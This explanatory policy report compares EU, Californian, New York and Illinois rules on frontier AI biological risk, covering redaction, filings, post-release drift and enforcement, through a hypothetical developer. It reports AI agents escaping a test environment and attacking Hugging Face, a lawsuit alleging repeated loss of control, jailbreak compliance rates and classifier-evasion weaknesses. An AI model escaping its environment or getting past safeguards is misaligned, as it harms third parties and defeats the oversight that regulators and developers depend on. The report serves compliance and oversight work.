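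Later, larger Chinese models may well cross the EU threshold. Their developers would then need an authorised representative in the EU and a biological risk assessment like Larkfield's. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025. A developer that still hadn't signed would have to show that it complied by other means. Its Chinese filing would be weak evidence, because the tests for that filing need not include any biology.

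### Whether separation leaves people with different protection

The best-known measurements concern Chinese models in general. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The requests were not specifically about biology, the testers ran downloaded weights without DeepSeek's own filters, and the model is now more than a year old. The result suggests that the refusals trained into the model were weak, but it doesn't show how DeepSeek's hosted service would have responded to a user in Beijing.

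Some features of the Chinese service may protect better. Verified identities deter people who fear arrest, and the duty to report illegal use to the authorities is broader than anything in the Western laws. A less capable model also provides less uplift, although this advantage shrinks as Chinese models improve. The main weaknesses are that there is no biological test and no duty to explain publicly what biological safeguards a filed model has. Europeans can read OpenAI's framework and criticize it as vague, but Chinese filing rules do not require Alibaba to publish an equivalent document for iPhone owners in Shanghai.

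The Chinese stack probably has weaker safeguards against biological misuse but makes it easier to identify the person responsible. Identification helps least against the most dangerous attackers, who may use stolen accounts or not expect to survive.

The extra risk also falls on people outside China, since biological harm crosses borders. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, so an attacker in another country can use one without a Chinese iPhone. Apple's decision to put Qwen in Siri adds less biological risk than it might seem to, because much of that risk came with the published weights.

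Researchers could compare refusal rates on borderline questions to detect regional settings and to separate the effects of Qwen's weights from those of its filters. They could send the questions, in Chinese and English, to Qwen on an iPhone in Shanghai, to Alibaba's international service and to a downloaded copy of the same version. If all three refused at the same rate, the protection would probably come from the weights. If the downloaded copy answered much more often, the protection would come mostly from filters. A difference between the two hosted services would suggest that Alibaba sets those filters differently in China and abroad.

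## Deciding which biological details to publish and which to redact

California and New York require Larkfield to tell the public how it handles biological risk, and the EU's Code does in some cases. China's filing rules do not. Some of the detail behind these disclosures could help an attacker. A test question about a dangerous procedure may contain part of the answer, and a list of phrasings that get past a classifier would show an attacker how to evade it. A competitor could also save months of work by copying Larkfield's test methods or its classifier's training data.

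Some figures are much more dangerous to publish than others. Suppose Larkfield tests its strict classifier with 1,000 harmful requests and it misses 50, or 5%. An attacker who learns this can expect to need about 20 attempts, and could have found out roughly as much by trying. But if 100 of the requests use one style of phrasing, and the classifier misses 41 of those and only 9 of the other 900, an attacker who knows about that style can expect to need only two or three attempts. The public can judge the classifier fairly well from the overall miss rate, and the breakdown by style mostly helps people who want to get past it.

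### What each law lets a developer remove

SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, allows only redactions that are "necessary" to protect one of a few listed interests. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses nearly the same words, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that the final RAISE Act kept the rule. Morrison Foerster calls the two states' transparency reports identical, which is correct for redaction.

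Under the Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, developers give the AI Office the full documents and publish summaries.

| | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Framework and transparency report, with any redactions | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary to assess or mitigate the risk |
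| Grounds for removing detail | The developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, or compliance with federal or state law | Keeping safety and security measures effective, or protecting sensitive commercial information |
| Duty to explain removals | Describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for it allows | None |
| What the regulator gets | The published version | Full framework and full model report |
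| How long the developer keeps the full record | Five years | Ten years after the model goes on the market, for documentation of tests and safeguards |

The most important difference is who can read the redacted text. Under the European Commission's version of Measure 1.4, the AI Office gets access to the unredacted framework within five business days of the developer confirming it, so redactions in the EU hide details only from the public. Redactions in California and New York also hide them from officials, because neither state's law requires developers to submit the unredacted version.

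According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, New York's first RAISE bill gave the Attorney General access to the unredacted safety protocol. Under the final act, the Attorney General would presumably have to demand the full text in an investigation, which is when the five-year rule would matter. DIGIT may close part of this gap, since the act lets it consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

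The states also limit the grounds for redaction. These grounds cover the developer's own trade secrets, but not a supplier's wish for secrecy alone, embarrassment, or fear of a lawsuit. If a developer redacted most of its biological results without a good reason, the Attorney General could argue that it had not published a compliant document, a violation that carries the usual penalties.

Larkfield could remove a biological detail from its Californian report if publishing it would endanger US national security, but it would still have to give the AI Office that detail in the model report unless a national security law that binds Larkfield required the redaction. This exception would matter if, for example, a US agency had helped with a biological test and classified part of the result.

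The Code also waives the public summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. If Larkfield's smaller variant qualifies and is too small to fall under the state laws, Larkfield will send the AI Office a model report on it but might not publish anything.

### Whether the filings stay confidential

California exempts three kinds of document from its Public Records Act: critical safety incident reports, assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports from employees under the whistleblower provisions. The Legislature explained that disclosing them "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident."

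New York exempts the first two. IRMI, which publishes reference material on risk and insurance, notes that the exemption also covers reports that DIGIT passes to other government bodies. But state law cannot bind a federal agency. If either state sent a copy to one, whether the copy stayed secret would depend on the exemptions in the federal Freedom of Information Act.

New York's text appears to contain a drafting error. The exemption for internal-use assessments refers to section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, since the act separately provides for confidential submission. Larkfield should still mark these filings as confidential and leave out any biological detail that the summary does not need.

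Neither state's exemption mentions frameworks. If DIGIT began to require full frameworks, or Larkfield volunteered its own to show good faith, the company would have to rely on general exemptions in the records laws, such as those for trade secrets. It should settle with the office whether those exemptions apply before sending anything.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and security interests when handling the information they receive. The model report needs this protection more than any state filing does because it contains random samples from each relevant biological test. A developer can give the AI Office access through a public link or a secure channel that the office specifies, but only the secure channel makes sense for a biological report.

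### Sorting the details

Larkfield can sort every detail into one of three groups: public, regulator only and internal. In practice, regulator-only details go mostly to the AI Office. Larkfield does not send internal details unprompted, but the AI Office can ask for more test samples and for detailed descriptions of the tests and safeguards.

1. Split the document into separate facts. A sentence that names a test, gives the score and explains a failure contains three, and often only one of them has to go.
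2. Ask a biologist and someone experienced in attacking safeguards whether the fact would help an attacker do something that public sources or a few attempts would not.
3. Ask whether competitors would gain from the fact and whether Larkfield has really kept it secret. Anything in last year's conference talk is no longer a trade secret.
4. Ask whether readers would judge the risk differently without the fact. If they would, look for a safer version, such as a total instead of a breakdown.
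5. Choose the group, write the justification, and set a date for reviewing it.
6. Compare the result with everything else the group of companies has published.

The staff who ran a test with disappointing results should not decide alone what to withhold about it. Larkfield Ireland's directors should also see the full list of redactions, since they answer to the AI Office for the model report.

| Detail | Help to an attacker | Trade secret | Value to the public | Group |
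|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants and success rates | Very little | No | High | Public |
| Uplift that triggers stronger safeguards | Very little | No | High | Public |
| Share of all harmful requests missed | Some | No | High | Public |
| Style of request that gets past the classifier | Great | No | Low, once readers know that a weakness exists | Regulator only |
| Topics the model should refuse | Little if broad, more if exact | No | High for biologists | Broad list public, exact boundaries regulator only |
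| Test questions and answers | Sometimes great | Often | Fairly low | Samples regulator only, the rest internal |
| Classifier training data | Some | Yes | Low | Internal |

The justification for a redaction should be specific enough that a reader could disagree with it. "Redacted for safety reasons" could justify any redaction. A better notice would read: "We removed the style of request that most often got past the classifier, because attackers could use it until we finish retraining." Sometimes the notice itself is risky. If Larkfield wrote that it had removed the name of the one pathogen its classifier handles badly, attackers would know to look for it. The state laws allow for this by requiring developers to explain a redaction only as far as the reason for it permits.

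National Law Review recommends recording redaction decisions in the same inventory as the frameworks, transparency reports and update dates. Larkfield can add the full text, the reason and the reviewer's name. It may as well keep all of this for ten years, because separate retention periods for one set of biological records would make mistakes more likely.

### One paragraph in three versions

This invented paragraph from Larkfield's internal record combines the novice trial with the classifier test. "Task K" and "style P" stand for details that a real record would spell out.

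> In October 2026, 20 novices worked with a lightly guarded copy of the model and 20 worked without AI. Six people in the first group and three in the second completed task K, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure. The 95% interval for the difference was −10 to +40 percentage points, so we could not rule out an uplift of 25 points, our threshold. Most successes with the model came after it corrected a mistake at step 7. The output classifier missed 50 of 1,000 harmful requests, including 41 of the 100 in style P. We paid Northmere $1.2 million for classifier training data.

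The model report for the AI Office keeps everything that bears on the risk and adds the samples:

> In October 2026, 20 novices worked with a lightly guarded copy of the model and 20 worked without AI. Six of those with the model and three of those without AI completed task K, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure. The 95% interval for the difference was −10 to +40 percentage points, so we could not rule out an uplift of 25 points, our threshold. Most successes with the model came after it corrected a mistake at step 7. The output classifier missed 50 of 1,000 harmful requests, including 41 of the 100 in style P. Annex 4 describes task K and how we scored it. Annex 5 contains random samples of inputs and outputs from both tests.

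The transparency report for California and New York, which can also supply the EU's public summary, leaves out the task and the style:

> In October 2026, 20 novices worked with a lightly guarded copy of the model and 20 worked without AI. Six and three of them, respectively, completed a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure. The trial was too small to rule out an uplift of 25 percentage points, our threshold for stronger safeguards, so we treat the model as having reached it. Our output classifier missed 50 of 1,000 harmful requests and was much weaker against one style of request. [We removed details of the task and the style because they could help someone obtain dangerous instructions. The EU's AI Office has both. We will review this redaction by 1 June 2027.]

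The payment to Northmere needs no redaction notice because no law requires Larkfield to disclose it. Larkfield does need to mention the weakness, because publishing the 5% figure without saying that one style of request succeeded far more often could be misleading, and both states penalise misleading statements.

Developers would do better still to retrain the classifier before launch and then publish both the old weakness and the new result. SecureBio did something similar with the weak refusals it found in GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had supplied an updated variant by the time SecureBio published its report, so readers learned about a fault that attackers could no longer use in the same form.

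The final check is whether a redacted detail can be worked out from another document. Suppose Larkfield Ireland writes its own EU summary and adds, to reassure readers, that the classifier missed only 9 of 900 requests in ordinary styles. Anyone who also has the document reporting 50 misses in 1,000 requests can subtract and find that the remaining style got through 41 times in 100. The company meant to withhold that figure, but two people revealed it through decisions that were each sensible on their own.

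Larkfield should therefore compare the transparency report with the EU summary, the system card, research papers, talks, the outside evaluator's report and anything its partner in China publishes. It should also check the files themselves, because text under a black box in a PDF can often still be copied. Once a detail is public in one region, Larkfield can hardly argue that it needs to be redacted in another.

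### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes its three CBRN tiers and gives examples of what a model could do at each, but it does not give the test scores that would put a model in a tier. OpenAI says it sets such performance levels in advance but makes its judgement by weighing all the evidence together, so a single published cut-off might make the process look more precise than it is.

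Publishing the cut-offs seems unlikely to help an attacker, since nobody can learn how to make a weapon from the pass mark on a biology test. OpenAI has already disclosed its pass mark for its biological knowledge test. A more likely reason for leaving the cut-offs out of the framework is that California can penalise a developer for failing to follow what it publishes there. Omitting them for that reason would be a sensible legal precaution, but avoiding penalties is not a statutory ground for redaction.

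OpenAI does not need a ground for redaction, because it has not redacted anything. A developer must describe and justify what it removes from a document, but it has nothing to justify if it writes a general document from the start, as long as the text still covers the required topics. This is probably the largest weakness in the redaction rules, because a company can avoid explaining why it withheld a detail by never writing it down.

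In December 2025, Anthropic posted its Frontier Compliance Framework in an online viewer that made the text hard to copy or download. SB 53 requires developers to publish the framework "clearly and conspicuously" but does not specify a file format. One reader then used Claude, Anthropic's model, to extract the PDF from the data the viewer loaded.

The viewer gave almost no protection, because an attacker could have read any dangerous detail in the framework on the screen. Anthropic had presumably checked that there were none, so the viewer mainly inconvenienced people who wanted to search the text or compare it with a later version. A company that wants outsiders to trust its redactions should post an ordinary file and keep earlier versions available.

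Recent system cards include a fair number of biological scores. Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2 give the scores and the subject of the biological scenario, which is enough to understand the exercise. An attacker would want the participants' actual reports, which the scores cannot replace.

OpenAI has published refusal rates that show attackers that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is its most permissive model on biology. But OpenAI gives that model only to approved organisations, so the main danger is that the figures give attackers more reason to steal those organisations' passwords. The public benefit seems to outweigh this danger, because readers can see how much the company relies on vetting.

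The Mythos 5.2 results still lack a cut-off for CB-2. Anthropic may be withholding the number, or it may never have set one. A redaction notice would show which, but a developer that has simply left a number out has no duty to write a notice.

### Telling a justified redaction from a convenient one

The main criticism of redaction is that it can hide weak evidence. A developer could test eight novices, find no added risk, call its model safe and then withhold the number of participants "for public safety". No state official would see the full text without an investigation. Interpreting the redaction grounds broadly would bring back some of the patchy reporting that SB 53 was meant to end.

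Publication can itself cause harm. A developer can lift an unnecessary redaction later, but it cannot recall a working method for getting past its biological classifier once that method is public. Only a small share of the people who can download a public file want to check the developer's work.

Both arguments are sound, but they mostly concern different facts. A reader needs the number of participants, the comparison group and the threshold to spot a weak test, and an attacker learns nothing useful from them. The phrasings that get past the filter are dangerous to publish and add little to a reader's judgement once the reader knows the overall rate. The reply therefore justifies much less secrecy than a developer might claim.

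Test questions are the hard case because a reader cannot judge a biology test without seeing what it asks, and some questions may be too dangerous to print. Someone else has to read them on the public's behalf. The AI Office can do this if it has enough biologists, but in July 2025 the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that it needed many more people. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. An outside evaluator can also help, because the Code expects developers to let evaluators control the publication of their own findings.

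An outsider who finds a gap in a biological report can look for several signs:

- **The missing fact would not help anyone attack.** A withheld sample size or test date is suspicious, while a withheld prompt is not.
- **The notice is too vague to test.** A developer with a real hazard can usually name the kind of detail it removed and the misuse it fears.
- **The gaps favour the developer.** If a report gives percentages for every test with a reassuring result and only adjectives for the others, hazard is an unlikely explanation.
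- **Other developers publish the same thing.** If three rivals disclose their thresholds without apparent harm, the fourth should explain why its own are different.
- **A figure disappears when it gets worse.** This is easy to check for anyone who has kept the previous report.
- **Nobody independent has seen the full version.** An evaluator who has read it can say publicly whether the missing parts would change the conclusion.

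None of these signs proves that a developer is hiding something. For instance, a developer may drop a figure because it stopped running a saturated test. But the transparency report must include a way for the public to contact the developer, so an outsider can ask about a missing figure. If a developer will not say how many people took part in its trial, even after someone points out that the number could not help an attacker, it is probably not withholding the number for safety.

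## Keeping the filings true after release

Larkfield's framework, model report and transparency report describe the model as it was on 22 February 2027, the day it went on sale. Some of what they describe will probably have changed by the summer.

### How compliance lapses

Developers often keep training a model after release. Larkfield might use more reinforcement learning to improve the model's coding, and the same training could make it better at planning laboratory work. Customers would then be using weights that the outside evaluator never tested. Larkfield may not think to measure the model's biological capabilities again, because it wasn't trying to change them. A model can also become more useful to an attacker without further training, for example if Larkfield connects it to software for designing DNA.

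Staff also retune safeguards, usually because legitimate users complain. Anthropic announced its retrained biology classifier for Fable 5, but a series of small adjustments is easier to overlook. Suppose Larkfield loosens its classifier four times in a year, and each change adds 1.5 percentage points to the share of harmful requests it misses. The miss rate rises from 5% to 11%, while the transparency report still gives 5%.

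If Larkfield requires a new safeguard test whenever a single change adds more than three points, none of the four changes triggers one. If it compares the rate after each change with the rate in its latest filing, the third change triggers a test, because the total increase has reached 4.5 points. Every comparison should therefore be with the filing.

A framework can become untrue when staff change what they do and nobody updates the framework, or when the company rewrites it and staff keep following the old version. Larkfield needs one person who sees every change to the weights, classifiers and account rules before it takes effect and can stop it. That person has to check whether the change weakens a biological safeguard or makes any published sentence false.

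### One calendar for Larkfield

The fixed dates below apply if Larkfield makes no major changes to the model. If a deadline falls on a weekend, the table lists the Friday before.

| When | What Larkfield does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April, 30 July and 29 October 2027, 28 January 2028 | Sends summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | California and New York |
| 1 June 2027 | Reviews the redaction in its transparency report | It promised readers that it would |
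| 20 August 2027 and 18 February 2028 | Decides whether the model report needs an update | EU |
| Early December 2027 | Reviews the framework and whether staff followed it | EU, California and New York |
| From 1 January 2028 | Has a framework for Illinois and undergoes a yearly independent audit | Illinois |
| Before or when a substantially modified model goes on sale | Publishes a new transparency report | California and New York |
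| Within 30 days of a material change to the framework | Publishes the new version and the reasons | California and New York |
| After a reportable incident | Reports within 72 hours in New York, 15 days in California, and 2 to 15 days under the Code | All three |

New York determines the dates for the internal-use summaries. Its current guidance makes them due 30 days after each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review. Larkfield can choose the same dates for California. It should ask New York whether the first summary must cover the last quarter of 2026, which came before the act took effect.

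These summaries matter for biology because Larkfield's own staff can use the lightly guarded copy of the model that its testers used. If a company biologist can query that copy without a classifier, the summary should cover that risk.

The six-month review has exceptions. In its framework, OpenAI says it will not consider an update necessary in any of these cases:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update
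- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code

A compliance team could misread the exception for unchanged capabilities. In the example of the loosened classifier, the model's capabilities haven't changed, so the six-month review alone might not lead to an update. But OpenAI also promises an update whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. A miss rate that has more than doubled would probably meet that test.

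OpenAI gives further training, riskier uses of the model and serious incidents as examples of triggers. Between full assessments it may run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model. Larkfield could use its short set of biology benchmarks for this. If a developer deliberately makes a change that requires an update, the Code says it must finish the assessment and the updated report before it puts the changed model on the market. Larkfield therefore can't release the changed model and leave the assessment and report until the next six-month review.

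California and New York give a developer 30 days to publish a changed framework (for California, see Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*). During that time, the public may be reading rules the company no longer follows. Larkfield can avoid this by publishing the new version before staff start working under it.

A biological incident may require several reports. If someone died, Larkfield would have 10 days under the Code to file an initial report, and would then have to file progress reports at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, as Kodama and Chen set out. Under both state laws, Larkfield would also have to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

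According to IRMI, New York's short report covers the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Larkfield can file this within 72 hours and amend it later, then use the same facts in its reports to the AI Office and California.

### How a promise to one regulator binds a developer elsewhere

California's self-binding rule lets the state fine a large developer for breaking a promise in its own framework, even one made only to satisfy the AI Office. New York's Attorney General will have the same power from 1 January 2027.

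The Code commits signatories to a state-of-the-art safety framework. In its Frontier Governance Framework (FGF), OpenAI accordingly "commits to ensuring that this FGF is state-of-the-art", in a sentence that mentions both the Code and California's SB 53. SB 53 itself sets no such standard, but if other developers adopted much better methods for testing biological safeguards and OpenAI did not, California could argue that OpenAI had broken its own framework.

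OpenAI also promises to write a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed its framework. It limits this promise to the EU Code, so Californian officials would have difficulty enforcing it.

SB 53 protects honest and reasonable statements, but not broken promises. If Larkfield promised to test its classifier every month and a manager forgot in July, the state could seek a penalty, although the amount would depend on how serious the lapse was.

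A first broken promise could cost Larkfield up to $2 million, $1 million in each state. A second could cost up to $4 million, because New York's maximum rises to $3 million. These are small sums for a group with $2 billion in revenue. But neither law, as lawyers have summarised it, specifies how to count violations. A classifier that was off for 30 days might count as one violation or 30, which would change the maximum considerably.

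The safest promises for a developer are often vague ones, which are hard for anyone else to check. "We apply appropriate safeguards to biology requests" is almost impossible to break. "An output classifier checks every public biology request" is easy to verify, but a ten-minute outage would break it. Larkfield could add that if the classifier fails, the model declines biology requests until the classifier is working again. Engineers could then keep the promise during an outage, and an auditor could still check it.

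### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Adding a condition can greatly change a promise. Anthropic had pledged in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Semafor reported, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

If Anthropic's Californian framework had contained the old version of the pledge, the Attorney General would have had to prove that the safeguards were inadequate and that development continued in order to enforce it. Enforcing the new version would also have required proof that Anthropic had a significant lead. Anthropic would know its own unreleased models but could only guess at its rivals', and it could nearly always point to a competitor that seemed close.

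The condition is defensible. If a careful developer pauses alone, a rival with weaker biological safeguards may take the lead, and the public may be no safer. But if every leading developer adopts the same condition, each can claim that it isn't far enough ahead to pause. The new wording may be a more honest account of what Anthropic would do, but outsiders could rarely show that Anthropic had broken it.

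Anthropic later reworded its CB-2 threshold, which creates a similar difficulty for reports that say only "below CB-2". Larkfield should copy the full wording of each biological threshold into every report that relies on it.

### The Midas Project's allegation

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public allegation under SB 53's rule binding developers to their own frameworks. It accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute, which centered on wording. The case concerned hacking rather than biology, but a biological safeguard could cause the same argument.

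OpenAI had treated the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

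OpenAI's position had two weaknesses. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but explained its reading in a report released with the model instead of clarifying the framework beforehand. It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and expert judgement. But ambiguous wording makes it harder for the state to prove a violation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

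The Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty or court ruling on the allegation appears to have become public since, so outsiders can't tell whether the office rejected the complaint, settled it or never pursued it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because the law lets companies write their own plans and change them.

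A biological framework might require outside testing of a model "if it reaches Tier 2 and will be widely available". If Larkfield released a Tier 2 model to 5,000 companies but not to the public, its lawyers and its critics could disagree about whether it was "widely available". Larkfield should define the term before release, perhaps as access for more than 100 organisations.

### How regulators check

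Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers and fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, a request must state its purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The AI Office could ask Larkfield for every change to its biological classifier since February, with the miss rate before and after each one. If Larkfield resent its original model report, it could mislead the Commission, even though the report was accurate when written. The Commission does not have to publish such requests, so outsiders can't easily tell how often it has asked about biology.

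DIGIT, the New York office that runs registration, will also oversee incident reporting. Members of the public can report incidents to it, so it may hear about a biological incident before the developer files anything. National Law Review advises companies to record when relevant facts became known, who assessed them and when staff decided whether to report. Without those records, Larkfield would find it hard to show when its 72-hour reporting period began.

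New York Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November 2026 to bring cases under the RAISE Act. James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead the unit and was still hiring staff (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The unit will also give technical help to other investigators in the office (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026). It has no enforcement record yet, and how useful it is in biological cases will depend on whether it hires or consults people who understand them.

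Employees may be a better source than documents. According to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*, James invited workers at AI companies in September to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. An engineer who knows the company loosened a biological classifier without updating its filings could report it there long before an audit.

California has gone furthest in court, though not over biology. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His office then served a subpoena and said it was monitoring the industry's broader compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*,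 2026).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance law rather than SB 53, but he alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A company's promises can therefore become evidence against it under older consumer law, even if it left them out of its SB 53 framework.

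The choice of law affects what the state can win. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The state is seeking only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, though an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more.

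Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had engaged constructively, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory had found. No court has ruled on the claims.

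The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during experiments while assuring the public that it kept those experiments under strict control. This could apply directly to biological work, because developers also remove safeguards to measure biological capability. Larkfield should therefore make sure its public description of these tests matches the access controls and monitoring its staff use.

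State attorneys general seem likely to bring more cases against AI companies under general consumer law. They have mostly relied on that law so far, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), and thirteen new attorneys general take office in January 2027.

### Signs of drift

Illinois's yearly audits will not depend on a complaint or an incident. Larkfield can run a trial audit in the autumn of 2027, while it still has time to correct what it finds. For biological safeguards, an auditor should look for these signs:

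- The classifier threshold in use differs from the one in the latest model report.
- The fingerprint of the weights on sale matches no version that biologists tested.
- Staff labelled a series of changes "not substantial" without adding up their effects.
- The share of biology requests that the classifier blocks has fallen sharply, and nobody can explain why.
- Larkfield skipped a six-month update because a better model was less than a month away, but that model is still unreleased three months later.
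- The internal-use summaries repeat the same paragraphs each quarter, although staff have started using a more capable model.
- The person responsible for a biological commitment has left, and nobody has taken over.
- Suspicious accounts wait longer for human review than they did at release.
- Vetted laboratories keep their access after the project or the staff that justified it have gone.

Each sign could have an innocent explanation. For example, blocked requests may fall because students are on holiday. The auditor should ask for the record that supports the explanation, and should worry more if staff write that record only after being asked for it.

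The auditor should test some promises directly. If Larkfield says that a classifier checks every public biology request, the auditor can draw a random sample of these requests from the whole year and see whether each has a classifier score. If the classifier missed 1% of requests because of outages or routing errors, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missed request (1 − 0.99^300). To detect a gap of 0.1% with the same confidence, the auditor would need about 3,000 requests. The auditor should draw the sample from the servers' traffic records, because a request that bypassed the classifier may not appear in the classifier's log.

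## Getting one regime to accept compliance with another

In 2027 Larkfield will send much the same biological findings to Brussels, Sacramento and Albany, and from 2028 an auditor will check its framework again for Illinois. Governments have four ways to reduce this repetition, but in public debate people often call them all "harmonisation" without distinguishing them.

Under preemption, a national law displaces state laws on the same subject. Under an equivalence clause, both laws stay in force, but complying with one also counts as complying with the other. Under mutual recognition, governments accept tests or audits that each other's inspectors have done or approved. With a shared standard or reporting form, several authorities ask for the same thing in the same words, but no law changes.

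| Tool | Who must act | What Larkfield would save on biology |
|---|---|---|
| Federal preemption | Congress and the president | State frameworks, reports and registration, unless the federal law asks for them too; nothing in the EU |
| Equivalence clause | A legislature, then usually an agency that names the outside rule it accepts | Only the duties the clause covers, which in California and New York means incident reports |
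| Mutual recognition | Two governments, after checking each other's testers | A second biological test or audit, where both sides require one |
| Shared standard or form | Standards bodies and regulators | Staff time spent rewriting one result for several readers |

None of these would by itself loosen or tighten a classifier, since the Western laws don't specify how strict it must be. Larkfield would mostly save the work of proving the same thing again.

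### The equivalence clauses in California, New York and Illinois

California's clause applies only to incident reporting. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. A developer that declares it will follow the designated rule then counts as complying "with this section", which is section 22757.13 on incident reports. The clause does not apply to the duties in section 22757.12 to write a framework, publish a transparency report and send summaries of risk from internal use.

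Only federal rules qualify. The office could not designate the Code of Practice or the RAISE Act, however strict they were.

The declaration also carries a risk for the developer, because breaking the designated federal rule then becomes a violation of California's law. The office can designate guidance as well as statutes, so a declaration could allow the California Attorney General to enforce federal advice that no federal agency could enforce.

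New York's clause, in the text from the New York State Senate, works the same way and is limited to the subdivision on reporting incidents. But a developer relying on a federal rule must send New York a copy of each report when it sends the report to the federal government. California has no such requirement, so if Larkfield reported a biological incident to a federal agency under a designated rule, California might not learn of it unless that agency chose to pass it on.

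The two states might also disagree about which federal rule is good enough. A federal deadline of 15 days would match California's, but it is hard to see how New York could call it equivalent to its own deadline of 72 hours.

A Senate amendment to Illinois's SB 315 directs the state's emergency agency to designate qualifying federal rules, whereas California and New York only permit designation. To qualify, a rule must match Illinois's requirements on incident reporting, catastrophic risk and independent audits. Compliance with a designated rule then counts towards the whole act. Wilson Sonsini calls the signed law's mechanism broader than those of the other two states, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a developer gets credit only for the corresponding requirements it meets.

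The audit condition may be hard to satisfy. A federal agency testing Larkfield's model for biological uplift would examine the model, whereas the Illinois auditor examines whether the company followed its own framework. A federal law that did not require an audit of the company would fail the condition, however good its biological tests were.

No state appears to have designated a federal rule by December 2026. There was little to designate, because federal arrangements for testing frontier models were voluntary.

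The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, an Illinois bill separate from the act Governor Pritzker signed, contained a much wider clause. It would have protected developers from liability for critical harms, including a biological attack that killed or seriously injured 100 people, if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the EU's Code or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. The bill would also have accepted compliance with another state's similar framework.

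Of these texts, only this one would have linked an American state's law to the Code, and it is a poor template. The bill required the testing agreement to give the agency access to the developer's models, but it did not require the models to do well in the tests. Larkfield could have signed, received an alarming result on biology, released the model anyway and kept its protection, as long as it had not been reckless. An equivalence clause should give credit for meeting the other regime's duties, not just for joining it.

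### What the AI Act accepts

The AI Act has no clause that treats compliance with an American law as compliance with its duties for general-purpose models. Article 55 lets providers use the Code of Practice to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following a harmonised standard has a stronger legal effect than following the Code because it gives the provider a presumption of conformity, so the Commission would have to show why a model that met the standard still fell short. No harmonised standard on biological evaluation of these models appears to exist yet.

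Larkfield can still send the AI Office its Californian framework as part of its evidence. A developer that has not signed the Code might do this when arguing that it complies by other adequate means. The office would then judge the framework on its merits, and a short description that meets California's requirements is unlikely to be enough.

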